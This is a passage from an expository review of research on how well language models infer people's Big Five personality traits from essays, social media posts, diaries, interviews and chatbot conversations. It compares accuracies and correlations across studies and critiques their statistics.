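Ji and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 only whether each person was high or low on a trait, and tested it on a tenth of each dataset. On the essays, the model chose the right label 57.4% of the time, averaged over the five traits. RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on most of the other essays, reached 57.3%. Telling GPT-3.5 to think step by step raised its accuracy to 57.8%, and showing it one labelled essay raised it to 58.2%, though that is no longer zero-shot prompting.

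The gains on the tweets look larger, but the test set was small. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7% with step-by-step reasoning, and to 62.7% when the prompt also asked for a sentence-level analysis. The test set was a tenth of the dataset, or about 30 people and 150 judgements over five traits, so these gains amount to five and eight more correct answers.

GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that there was not enough information to judge. In those cases, Ji and colleagues used the more common label from the training data. This gave every text a prediction to compare, but for some texts that reply may have been the best answer.

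Popa and colleagues compared the proprietary model GPT-4 with two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral. With the best prompt for each, GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate on the essays, averaging 58.2% compared with 57.4% for Llama 3 and 57.2% for Mixtral. GPT-4 was better at following long instructions. When one prompt asked the models to fill in a 50-item questionnaire as if they were the writer, Llama 3 did not complete it for most people.

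GPT-4 could complete the questionnaire, but its neuroticism labels for the essays were right only 41% of the time. With more than 2,000 essays, that is too far below 50% to be chance. The team may have scored the neuroticism answers in the wrong direction. Reversing the labels would give 59%, in line with the other prompts.

Popa and colleagues found about the same level of performance on the essays as Piastra and Catellani, but they describe their results as close to random guessing, while Piastra and Catellani call ChatGPT's ability remarkable. Popa's team divided each model's scores at their median, and with such a split an accuracy of 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Both descriptions are defensible, because this result is poor for judging one student but respectable for a program that has never seen a labelled essay.

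Performance was worse on the 250 Facebook users whose posts are still public. Average accuracy ranged from 48% to 56%, depending on the model and prompt. Correlations were mostly below 0.1, compared with about 0.3 in the study by Peters and Matz. A tenth of these users had written fewer than 140 characters in total, while everyone in the earlier study had posted at least 200 updates. Accuracy improved when the team kept only the more active users.

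Ji and Popa also cite a supervised model with 81% accuracy on the essays, which makes zero-shot prompting look very weak. But 81% would correspond to a correlation above 0.8, much higher than the usual agreement between people's self-reports and their families' ratings of them. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, most other supervised models reach 55% to 65%. They suspect that the higher figure hides poor performance on one of the two labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because the labels are balanced. In their example, a model that correctly identifies 400 of 500 high scorers and 200 of 500 low scorers would have an accuracy of 60%, not the 80% they give. Until somebody explains or reproduces the 81%, it is not a good benchmark.

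### Saying "yes" too often

In 2025 experiments by Di Cursi and colleagues, a longer prompt with trait descriptions and adjectives reduced unusable answers but made small models say "yes" more often. Unusable answers fell most for Phi-3, from more than 80% of the essays to none.

Llama 3.1's judgements of openness on the public Facebook data are a good example of the bias. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper. Those for the short prompt include three fewer people because Llama gave unusable answers for them.

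| Prompt | Label from the questionnaire | Llama's answer: open | Llama's answer: not open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Open (175 people) | 107 | 68 |
| Short | Not open (72 people) | 34 | 38 |
| Long | Open (176 people) | 145 | 31 |
| Long | Not open (74 people) | 61 | 13 |

With the short prompt, Llama labelled 61% of the open people and 47% of the others as open, so it could tell the groups apart slightly. With the long prompt, it labelled 82% of both groups as open, so its answers carried no information about who was open.

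Despite this, accuracy rose from 59% to 63%, and the F1 score for the "open" label rose from 0.68 to 0.76. About 70% of these people are open, so a model raises both scores by labeling more people "open". A program that labeled everyone "open" would do better still, with 70% accuracy and an F1 of 0.83. But the F1 for "not open" fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each group separately.

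The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the bias. The longer prompt, as printed in the paper, describes in detail what should count as a "yes" but gives only a list of adjectives for "no". GPT-4 got only a short prompt, with instructions to answer "yes" for moderate as well as high levels of a trait.

The same tendency appears in other studies. When Ji and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, it labelled 75% of the female Twitter users and 70% of the male users as high in openness, though only about half of all the users were above average. In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave the student essays to GPT-4o. It labelled 94% of the students with high neuroticism as high, but also 88% of those with low neuroticism, so its accuracy for this trait was only 53%. Flattery does not explain this well, since high neuroticism is an unflattering label. Not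 all models lean the same way, and OpenChat, a smaller model, recognised only 10% of the highly agreeable students as agreeable.

Piastra and Catellani also used GPT-4o on these essays and found a correlation of 0.28 for neuroticism, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 59% if they had split both sets of scores at the median. The comparison is inexact because the prompts differed. Still, the model's output seems to have distinguished more neurotic students from less neurotic ones to some extent, but with the cutoff between high and low in the wrong place. Asking for a numerical score preserves the ranking and lets the researcher choose the cutoff.

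### Attempts to improve on direct scoring

*PsyCoT* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 would judge personality better if it first completed a questionnaire about the writer. The test used about 250 of the student essays. The model read an essay and then rated one BFI statement at a time, such as "The author is reserved", from 1 to 5. Its earlier ratings stayed in the conversation, and after the last statement for a trait it had to choose between high and low. The table compares this method with asking for the label directly. F1 is the average for the two labels, in percent.

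| Trait | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, questionnaire | F1, direct | F1, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 55.9 | 60.7 | 49.1 | 57.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 57.5 | 59.9 | 49.6 | 57.4 |
| Extraversion | 59.9 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Agreeableness | 59.1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Neuroticism | 61.1 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 56.6 |
| Average | 58.7 | 59.6 | 54.2 | 58.4 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the 4.2-point gain in F1, but accuracy rose by only 0.9 points (about 12 more correct labels out of more than 1,200) and fell for neuroticism. Most of the benefit therefore came from a better balance between "high" and "low" answers. That fits Piastra and Catellani's finding that adding questionnaire items to the prompt made almost no difference, although their model did not have to answer the items one by one.

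Small gains like this may disappear with a different test set or model version. Bhandarkar and colleagues used the same direct prompt with GPT-3.5 and got an average accuracy of 55%, almost four points lower than in the original paper.

The team devised its own method for finding the passages that matter. They prompted each model to describe what reveals a given trait in a text, then to mark the passages that met those criteria. If the model based its judgement on these passages, it should do worse without them. But removing them hardly changed average accuracy on the essays. GPT-4o stayed at 57%, Llama 3 dropped from 55% to 54%, and Mistral improved from 52% to 54%. OpenChat had the largest drop, from 55% to 51%.

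The relevant passages clearly influenced GPT-4o's answers, so for this model Bhandarkar and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models score people without paying much attention to relevant content. With those passages included, GPT-4o labelled 89% of the students with high openness and 80% of those with low openness as high. After they were removed, the figures were 46% and 25%. The passages had mostly made it label students "high" regardless of group. It told the two groups apart better without them, and accuracy for openness rose from 55% to 60%. For conscientiousness, removing the passages shifted its answers too far towards "low", and accuracy fell from 60% to 54%.

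Some of the markings were also plainly wrong. On another set of texts, ChatGPT marked a writer's sympathy for a grieving father as evidence that the writer lacked empathy. The marked passages did match what psychologists would expect in many ways, such as more social words from extraverts. But the team did not test whether models score people more accurately when they read only these passages, so there is no evidence yet that selecting them in advance helps.

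Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave open models a personal story and the beginning of a sentence describing its writer. They then measured how likely each model was to continue with each of 100 adjectives, such as "energetic" or "bashful", instead of asking it for a rating. They put the logarithms of these probabilities in a table X, with one row for each story and one column for each adjective. Some adjectives are more common than others, so the team centred the values to remove that difference.

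They then used singular value decomposition, which writes the table as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are patterns of adjectives that tend to rise and fall together, Σ measures each pattern's strength, and U gives each story's position on each pattern. The five strongest patterns accounted for 74.3% of the variation, and the team could match each to one of the Big Five. They predicted each trait from whether the story's position on the matching pattern was positive or negative.

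This method reached average accuracies of 67% to 79%, depending on the model, while direct scoring with GPT-4 had reached 70% in earlier work. The much larger improvement reported in the abstract, up to 21 points, comes from a second version, in which the researchers trained a regression on the adjective probabilities and known personality labels. This version reached 91%, but it is supervised, so a better comparison is another language model that they fine-tuned on the same task, which reached 87%.

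A more basic reason why none of these percentages can be compared with those for the student essays is that GPT-4 wrote the stories, following instructions to write as someone with particular traits. Extraversion is very easy to recognise in such stories. Direct scoring identified it correctly in 97% of them, compared with less than 60% of the real essays.

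## Interviews, diaries and streams of thought

Two research groups tried zero-shot prompting on interviews, diaries and recorded thoughts, where it should work well because these texts usually reveal more about people than tweets do. They got very different results. A team led from the University of Michigan found that models agreed with people's self-reports about as well as other people usually do, while a team at Kent State University in Ohio found almost no agreement for most traits.

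### Spoken thoughts and video diaries

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from just over 160 people. Some participants had said aloud whatever was on their minds, and others had recorded a short video diary every day. The researchers gave the transcripts to seven commercial language models and had them answer personality questions as each speaker would. The researchers compared the resulting Big Five scores with those from the speakers' own questionnaires.

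Agreement matched or exceeded several published benchmarks, including the usual agreement between self-ratings and other people's ratings, and the results of models trained specially for the task. Connelly and Ones had found correlations between 0.29 and 0.48 when comparing self-ratings with ratings by friends and relatives.

*Say what's on your mind*, the University of Michigan's press release about the study, begins by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. The participants' family and friends did not take part in the study, as the release acknowledges near the end. The comparison is with friends and relatives in other studies, who rated different people on different questionnaires.

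*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) describes the diaries in more detail. The 108 diarists were 18 to 40 years old. Each day they spent about a minute describing the day's most significant event, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. On average, participants recorded about 15 entries of 120 words each, or about 1,800 words per person. That is about half as much text as Peters and Matz had for each Facebook user, but all of it is about the speaker's own behaviour and feelings.

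With 108 people, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.55. The other sample was probably smaller, at somewhat over 50 people. The researchers also recruited the diarists so that about half were receiving or had received mental health treatment. That probably gave the sample a wider range of neuroticism than the general population, which tends to raise correlations.

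The average of all the models' scores agreed best with the self-reports. Averaging helps because some of each model's errors are its own, and these partly cancel out. Suppose that k models each have a correlation of r with the self-report, and a correlation of ρ with each other. If the models' scores are equally spread out, the correlation for their average is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Seven models that each reach 0.30 would together reach 0.35 if they correlate with each other at 0.7, and 0.40 if they correlate at 0.5. The gain is largest when the models make different mistakes.

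The models' scores were also related to the participants' emotions, stress and social behaviour in daily life, and to whether they had a psychiatric diagnosis or had sought treatment. This is useful evidence that the scores do more than match one questionnaire. But the diarists filled in surveys on the same days they recorded their videos. Someone who describes a furious argument on video will probably also report a stressful day, so finding a link between the two is much easier than predicting how that person will behave next year.

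In their own study, Ringwald and colleagues used the diaries to score psychological problems instead of the Big Five. Six models rated every entry from 0 to 100 on five kinds of problem, such as negative emotion, withdrawal from other people and lack of self-control. The participants had rated themselves on an 81-item inventory at the end of each day. The between-person correlations of the models' ratings with these self-ratings averaged 0.42, ranged from 0.32 to 0.61 and were highest for negative emotion.

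The researchers also tested whether the models could detect when someone was having a worse day than usual. The correlations within each person averaged 0.28, so a minute of speech appears to carry some information about the day as well as the person. The 0.42 correlation should not be used as a benchmark for the Big Five, because the self-ratings covered the same days as the diaries. The statistical model also estimated each person's underlying average, which removes some of the random day-to-day variation that would lower an ordinary correlation.

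### Interviews about stressful experiences

The Kent State team has published several papers on recorded interviews with people under stress. The first, by Zhu and Coifman (2025), tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on interviews with 102 people, 94% of them men. They were probably the firefighters who also appear in the later papers. Zero-shot correlations with the participants' self-reports ranged from −0.09 to about 0.19.

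Those papers use a pooled dataset of 555 adults from five earlier studies, 518 of whom had complete questionnaires. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on it. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added GPT-5 mini, and *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini again alongside several supervised models. Because the papers share the same participants and questionnaire answers, they do not independently confirm each other.

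The interviewers first asked participants to list everything they had done the day before. They then typically asked about a difficult situation in the participant's life, how the participant was coping with it, and a recent bad event and a recent good one. Participants could speak for up to three minutes on each, and the transcripts averaged 2,955 words. The questionnaire was the BFI-10, which has two items per trait.

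The table shows the zero-shot correlations. The 2025 figures come from the supplement to the second pooled study, *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025). The DeepSeek model is a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

| Trait | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek | GPT-5 mini, 2025 | GPT-5 mini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
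| Openness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Neuroticism | 0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

Only conscientiousness is consistently related to the self-reports, and the relation is weak. The best result, a correlation of 0.25, would put two people in the right order only 58 times in 100. With 518 people, chance usually shifts a correlation by at most about 0.09 in either direction, so the sample is large enough to rule out agreement close to what Wright and colleagues describe.

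The models' ratings matched each other much better than they matched the questionnaires. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini three times on the interviews of 50 people, shuffling the order of the segments. Agreement between runs was 0.81 to 1.00, depending on the trait, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between GPT-4.1 mini, Llama and DeepSeek was also fairly good, at 0.54 to 0.76. As with the Italian Facebook users, the models picked up similar things in the text, but these were only weakly related to people's answers about themselves.

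Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. GPT-4.1 mini performed about the same, while Llama's correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.22 to −0.02. Agreement between the three models dropped to between 0.11 and 0.34, apparently because the reasoning gave them more opportunity to diverge.

More text improved the predictions only up to a point. Predictions from the first 100 words mostly correlated with the self-reports at less than 0.06. The first 1,000 words gave the highest correlations, at 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and complete transcripts did no better. The 0.21 conflicts slightly with the main results, which give 0.25 for conscientiousness. The two 2025 papers also name different models for this test (GPT-4o mini in the first, GPT-4.1 mini in the second), so these figures are best treated as approximate.

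The models' average scores were also wrong, and they rated far too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious compared with the self-reports. For every trait, giving everyone the sample average would have produced a smaller root mean square error than any of the four models' direct ratings.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the difference between lasting traits and passing states. They give the example of a student who had just joined a sorority and talked about dinners, dancing and new friends. GPT-5 mini scored her extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but her self-report score was 2.0. The researchers suggest that the model rated her as a sociable person because she was describing an unusually sociable week.

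This is a reasonable concern about any single interview, but diaries and spoken thoughts are also full of passing moods and events, so it doesn't explain why they give much better results.

### High scores from fine-tuned models

The 2026 study also trained models on the interviews, using 414 people for training and the other 104 for testing. The best results came from GPT-4.1 mini, which the team fine-tuned twice with the same settings. They also fitted a regression to embeddings of the transcripts and fine-tuned RoBERTa. The table gives RoBERTa's best result for each trait across three settings.

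| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | RoBERTa, best setting | Regression on OpenAI embeddings | GPT-4.1 mini, first run | GPT-4.1 mini, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

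The correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness is unusually high, about twice what Park and colleagues reached with far more training data. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.69, so even a perfect measure of conscientiousness would be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.83.

Luck in the choice of test participants is unlikely to explain this. With 104 people, the 95% confidence interval for 0.72 runs from about 0.61 to 0.80. The two training runs add little reassurance, since they show only that repeating the training gives similar results. The study divided participants into training and test groups only once, and a different split could give somewhat different numbers.

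A more serious possibility is that the model learned which of the five original studies each person came from. The pooled dataset contains 103 active-duty firefighters, 61 patients with multiple sclerosis, 254 adults recruited after an injury or traumatic event, 84 first-year college students and 53 other adults from the community. The interview questions and answers differed between these groups. For example, someone who talks about lectures and a roommate is probably a student.

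If the groups also have different average scores, a model can do well by recognising the group and predicting its average. Its correlation would then be the square root of the share of total variance that lies between groups, so a correlation of 0.72 would require a share of 52%. Personality differences between groups such as students and firefighters are rarely nearly that large, so this could be the whole explanation only if the groups differed in some unusual way.

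The averages do look unusual. The table compares them with figures for a large internet sample that Srivastava and colleagues collected. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* converted those figures to a five-point scale. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

| Trait | Kent State interviews | Comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.35 (0.63) | 3.98 (0.66) |
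| Conscientiousness | 2.74 (1.30) | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.03 (1.09) | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 2.63 (1.13) | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 2.93 (1.23) | 3.04 (0.88) |

People usually rate themselves well above the midpoint on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The interviewees' averages were below the midpoint, and lower than the other sample's by about a point for agreeableness and 0.8 points for conscientiousness. Their scores on both traits were also much more spread out. Some extra spread is normal for a questionnaire with only two items per trait, but their openness scores showed none. The more a trait's spread exceeded the other sample's, the better the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini predicted it. From best predicted to worst, the traits were conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism, extraversion and openness.

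Large differences between the groups would produce this pattern. Suppose 60% of the participants come from groups that average 2 on conscientiousness and 40% from groups that average 4, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group. The whole sample would then have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.26, close to the real figures. A model that identified each participant's group and nothing else about them would reach a correlation of 0.77.

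A scoring error could produce such a gap. If some of the original studies stored certain answers in the opposite direction, agreeable people would appear disagreeable in those groups. This could also explain the weak zero-shot results. In the invented example, suppose the true average is 4 everywhere and the groups averaging 2 have reversed scores. A zero-shot model whose predictions correlated at 0.30 with the correct scores within every group would have a correlation of about −0.04 with the recorded scores in the pooled data, because the reversed groups would cancel out the others.

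This is an inference from the published averages, and the researchers report no such error, but some other details are consistent with it. For the statement "tends to be lazy", GPT-5 mini's predictions were off by 2.55 points on average, while answering 3 for everyone could never be off by more than 2. Errors that large could easily arise if the model and the stored answers used opposite ends of the scale for the same meaning. The sorority member's self-report also looks more like the person in the interview when reversed. Her extraversion and agreeableness would both be 4.0 instead of 2.0, compared with the model's 4.5 and 4.0.

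Other details fit a reversal less well. The predictions for "tends to be lazy" had a slightly positive correlation with people's answers, which a simple reversal throughout the dataset would not produce. If all the answers in some groups were reversed, openness should show a wide spread, but it does not. The student's neuroticism score is closer to the model's estimate as it stands than it would be if reversed. Conscientiousness would be among the traits most affected, yet zero-shot prompting predicted it best. An error might therefore involve, at most, some traits or items in some groups.

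The group-recognition explanation doesn't depend on a scoring error, and another result supports it. Zhu and colleagues trained a regression on embeddings using different numbers of people. For conscientiousness, it averaged 0.58 with 82 people and 0.48 with 414. Learning subtle signs of a trait should take many examples, while learning to tell firefighters from students may take only a few dozen. The researchers suggest that the decline may have occurred because they didn't adjust some settings for the size of the training sample. That could explain why more data didn't help, but it doesn't explain why 82 people were enough.

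Some evidence points the other way. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model had almost no success predicting conscientiousness, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.03, even though it could in principle have recognised the group just as easily. Its training may have gone badly, since the model is much older and the training sample was small.

The team could settle much of this with the data it already has. It reports correlations only for the pooled sample. If the fine-tuned model still reached a correlation of 0.72 among firefighters alone or students alone, it would be detecting differences between individuals. Training it on four groups and testing it on the fifth would be a stricter test. Until the team runs such tests, the fine-tuning results are weak evidence that interviews reveal conscientiousness this clearly.

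### Why the two groups disagree

Zhu and colleagues suggest that structured interviews may be harder to score than the freer speech that Wright and colleagues used, but the interview questions and diary prompts were quite similar. Diary participants were asked what happened, who was there, and how they behaved and felt. Interviewers asked about yesterday's activities and recent good and bad events. The interviews were also longer, averaging 2,955 words, compared with about 1,800 for all of a person's diary entries combined.

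The diaries have the advantage of covering about two weeks, so one bad day has less influence on an average of 15 entries than on an interview recorded that afternoon. But this cannot explain the good results for streams of thought, which did not depend on two weeks of daily entries.

The way the researchers prepared the transcripts could have made the predictions much less accurate. According to the December 2025 paper, they removed punctuation and a standard list of common English words, including "I", "my" and "not", so "I was not nervous" becomes "nervous". It is unclear whether the models always received this version, because GPT-5 mini's published explanation for the sorority member quotes complete phrases and mentions her "umm"s. But GPT-5 mini did no better in the 2026 study, which used the transcripts in conversational form with the interviewer's questions included.

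The difference in prompts is not a convincing explanation either. Wright and colleagues had the models answer questionnaire items as the speaker, whereas the results in the Kent State table come from asking for trait scores directly. But the Kent State team also asked for the ten BFI items one by one, and those correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.27. Zhu and Coifman found that estimating the items first improved the trait scores, but the results were still weak.

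A two-item questionnaire lowers correlations but doesn't reduce them to zero. Marengo and colleagues also used one and found positive correlations for all five traits, even though the Facebook posts they studied were probably less revealing than these interviews. Correcting for the questionnaire's unreliability can't make a zero or negative correlation positive.

Averaging the models' scores can't close the gap either. The three models in the first pooled study had an average correlation of 0.21 for conscientiousness. Given how closely the models agreed with each other, the formula above implies a correlation of about 0.23 for their combined score, which is below GPT-4.1 mini's 0.25. For extraversion, two of the three correlations were negative, and the combined score's correlation would be too.

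The models may account for part of the difference. The Kent State team used small or inexpensive models, while Ringwald and colleagues scored the same team's diaries with larger systems such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But on the student essays, GPT-4 and much smaller open models differed by only about one percentage point, so it would be surprising if the choice of model turned moderate agreement into none.

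Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the true correlation for a trait were 0.05, a sample of 108 people would produce a correlation of at least 0.30 less than 1% of the time. The Michigan samples are too small to measure the strength of the agreement precisely, but they leave little doubt that there is some.

That leaves the pooled sample as the most plausible main cause. Even without a scoring error, combining the groups creates a problem for zero-shot prompting. A patient asked about living with multiple sclerosis and a firefighter asked about a frightening emergency may sound different because of the questions, and a model can easily mistake their circumstances for their personalities. But the early study of 102 mostly male participants also had weak results, and if the participants were indeed all firefighters, pooling should not have affected them. The Kent State results are therefore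 a warning about this dataset, and possibly about interviews on stressful events, rather than good evidence that zero-shot prompting fails on speech in general.

### Self-descriptions and life stories

Other studies, some designed with hiring in mind, used text in which people describe themselves more directly. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several ways of scoring a large sample of written answers. Agreement with self-reports improved as the models became more sophisticated and more closely adapted to the task, and zero-shot prompting gave the worst results. This suggests an advantage for supervised models and, unlike the Kent State study, does not rely on five pooled groups of people under stress.

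But supervised models do not always perform better. *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simulated job interviews with 685 participants, who recorded their answers without a live interviewer. The zero-shot ratings were about as valid as those from an AI model built for the task, and sometimes more valid. A specialised model's performance depends on its training data, so it may lose its advantage when the questions or the applicants change.

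Some studies have also compared language models with people who read the same text. Derner and colleagues, in *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?*, collected texts from 155 Czech speakers and had ChatGPT and human raters estimate the writers' traits. ChatGPT was competitive with the human raters at matching the writers' self-reports, but it gave overly favourable scores on all five traits.

A study described in Mainz University's November 2026 press release *Chatbots with personality?* found a similar tendency. Sophie Körner and colleagues asked 70 people to describe themselves in German by answering questions about their interests, hopes and how they typically behave under stress. Ten human raters and six chatbots judged the writers' personalities from these answers. Both groups could draw some conclusions about the writers, but the chatbots gave higher ratings for some traits, including openness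 and self-esteem.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since the human readers could have been too harsh. Derner's comparison with self-reports is more informative about accuracy. The Mainz texts are also among the most heavily prompted, since explaining how one usually handles stress is much like answering a question on a neuroticism scale.

Interviews have also been used to predict more than trait scores. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each complete transcript to a language model and asked it to answer surveys as that person. The participants took the same surveys themselves, and again two weeks later.

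The simulated people's Big Five scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the real participants' scores, after an adjustment for how consistently the participants repeated their own answers. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the simulated people's answers were 85% as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers.

The 0.80 is not comparable with the other interview correlations, because the adjustment raises it and because it measures how closely, on average across participants, a simulation reproduced each person's own pattern of scores. Many people have similar patterns, because most rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. A simulation that always gave the typical American's answers would therefore get a fairly high average, even though it could not distinguish between participants.

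## Live conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot can ask for information that people leave out of their posts and diaries. Personality researchers were using chatbots to interview people before zero-shot scoring became common. In a study that Lubag (2024) describes in *Understanding ourselves through AI*, more than a thousand undergraduates chatted with a chatbot, and machine-learning models inferred their traits from the text. *Beyond Scales and Essays* compared chatbot interviews with short written essays. Scores from both agreed well with questionnaire scores but separated the traits less clearly than the questionnaires did.

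Neither result shows how much the chatbot's questions matter. The best evidence on that comes from *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), which varied the chatbot's instructions and kept the scoring the same.

### Six kinds of conversation

The researchers recruited 600 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 566 remained in the final sample. Each person chatted with GPT-4 in a web app until they had sent 15 messages. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not what the study was about. Afterwards they rated the conversation and filled in the 60-item BFI-2.

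The chatbot had one of three instructions, assigned at random.

| Chatbot's role | What the researchers told it to do |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Have a natural conversation, get to know the user and rate them on the Big Five, without ever revealing this |
| Acquaintance | Have a natural conversation, get to know the user and get a sense of their character, as if meeting for the first time |
| Assistant | Be a helpful assistant |

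The researchers also gave the participants instructions. They asked about half to talk as they would with somebody they had just met, and told the others they could use the chatbot as they would normally use ChatGPT, whether for questions, tasks or conversation. Combining the three roles with these two instructions gives six conditions. The published confidence intervals imply that each had between 88 and 100 people.

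The researchers scored each conversation by sending the transcript back to GPT-4 in a new request, which asked for a whole number from 1 to 5 on each trait, based on how the user responded and what they shared. They did this three times and averaged the answers. The scoring prompt was identical in all six conditions, so the covert assessor could improve the scores only through what ended up in the transcript, not through any impression it had formed along the way.

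### How much the instructions mattered

The table shows the correlations between GPT-4's scores and the self-reports. "Talk" means participants were asked to have a conversation, and "free" means they could use the chatbot as they liked.

| Trait | Assessment, talk | Assessment, free | Acquaintance, talk | Acquaintance, free | Assistant, talk | Assistant, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
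| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Extraversion | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Neuroticism | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Averaged over both groups of users, the correlation was 0.44 for the covert assessor, 0.22 for the chatbot that was getting to know the user and 0.12 for the ordinary assistant. These correlations correspond to putting two people in the right order 65, 57 and 54 times in 100.

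The instructions to the participants made no significant difference, which is a little surprising because people who have agreed to a real conversation might be expected to reveal more than people who want help with a task. But even the participants who had agreed to a conversation revealed little to the assistant, which did not ask personal questions and mostly waited for the next request.

The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so the gap between 0.44 and 0.12 can't be due to more open or more talkative people ending up with the assessor. The model, questionnaire, scoring prompt and number of turns were also the same, so the chatbot's instruction caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence about elicitation than comparing, for example, one team's tweets with another team's interviews.

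How the instruction worked is less clear. The obvious explanation is that the assessor asked about things that reveal personality, but people may also have written longer replies to it, since the researchers fixed the number of messages but not the number of words. The conversation may also have affected people's answers to the questionnaire. Someone who has just told a chatbot that they hate parties may want to stay consistent when they answer BFI-2 questions about their social life a few minutes later. If so, part of the 0.44 would come from this effort to be consistent. Giving the questionnaire a week earlier would have ruled this out.

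Peters and colleagues' claim that their inferences were more accurate than those in previous work on static text holds only for the assessment condition. GPT-4 had reached 0.31 on Facebook posts, which is better than it did here as an acquaintance or an assistant, though the posts gave it about 3,400 words per person. The 0.44 comes from the condition in which the model was secretly trying to assess someone, so it doesn't show how accurately ChatGPT can infer its users' personalities from everyday requests.

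Across the whole sample, GPT-4 also underestimated all five traits on average, by about 0.4 points for openness to about 1.6 for neuroticism on the five-point scale. On the student essays, ChatGPT had instead greatly overestimated neuroticism. Perhaps people express fewer worries in fifteen polite messages to a chatbot than when they write down their thoughts as they come. The errors and correlations differed only slightly between demographic groups.

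### How certain the weakest result is

Of the six conditions, the one with an assistant that people could use freely comes closest to uncontrolled text. Its correlations average 0.11, but this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 88 people.

The usual way to find the margin is to convert the correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes its sampling error roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.11, the converted value is also 0.11. The margin is 1.96/√85, or 0.21, so the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.32, which converts back to −0.10 to 0.31. A correlation of 0.11 for a single trait is thus compatible with no relation, and barely compatible with the accuracy GPT-4 reached on Facebook posts.

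Peters and colleagues tested only whether each correlation was above zero (a one-sided test), and four of the ten correlations in the two assistant conditions were significant. Only one of these, agreeableness among people asked to have a conversation, has a two-sided 95% interval that excludes zero, and the lower end of that interval is 0.003.

The ten assistant correlations, which come from 179 people, average 0.12. This average is less noisy than the result for any single trait. If the errors for the five traits were independent, its margin of error would be about 0.07 either way. The errors are not fully independent, because the same people supplied all five traits, but the conversations very probably do reveal some information about personality, though it is much less clear which traits they reveal.

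By the same rough calculation, the assessor's lead over the acquaintance, a little more than 0.2, is far larger than chance would explain. The acquaintance's lead over the assistant is about 0.1, only just beyond what chance could produce. So there is strong evidence that covert assessment helps, but only tentative evidence that friendly small talk does.

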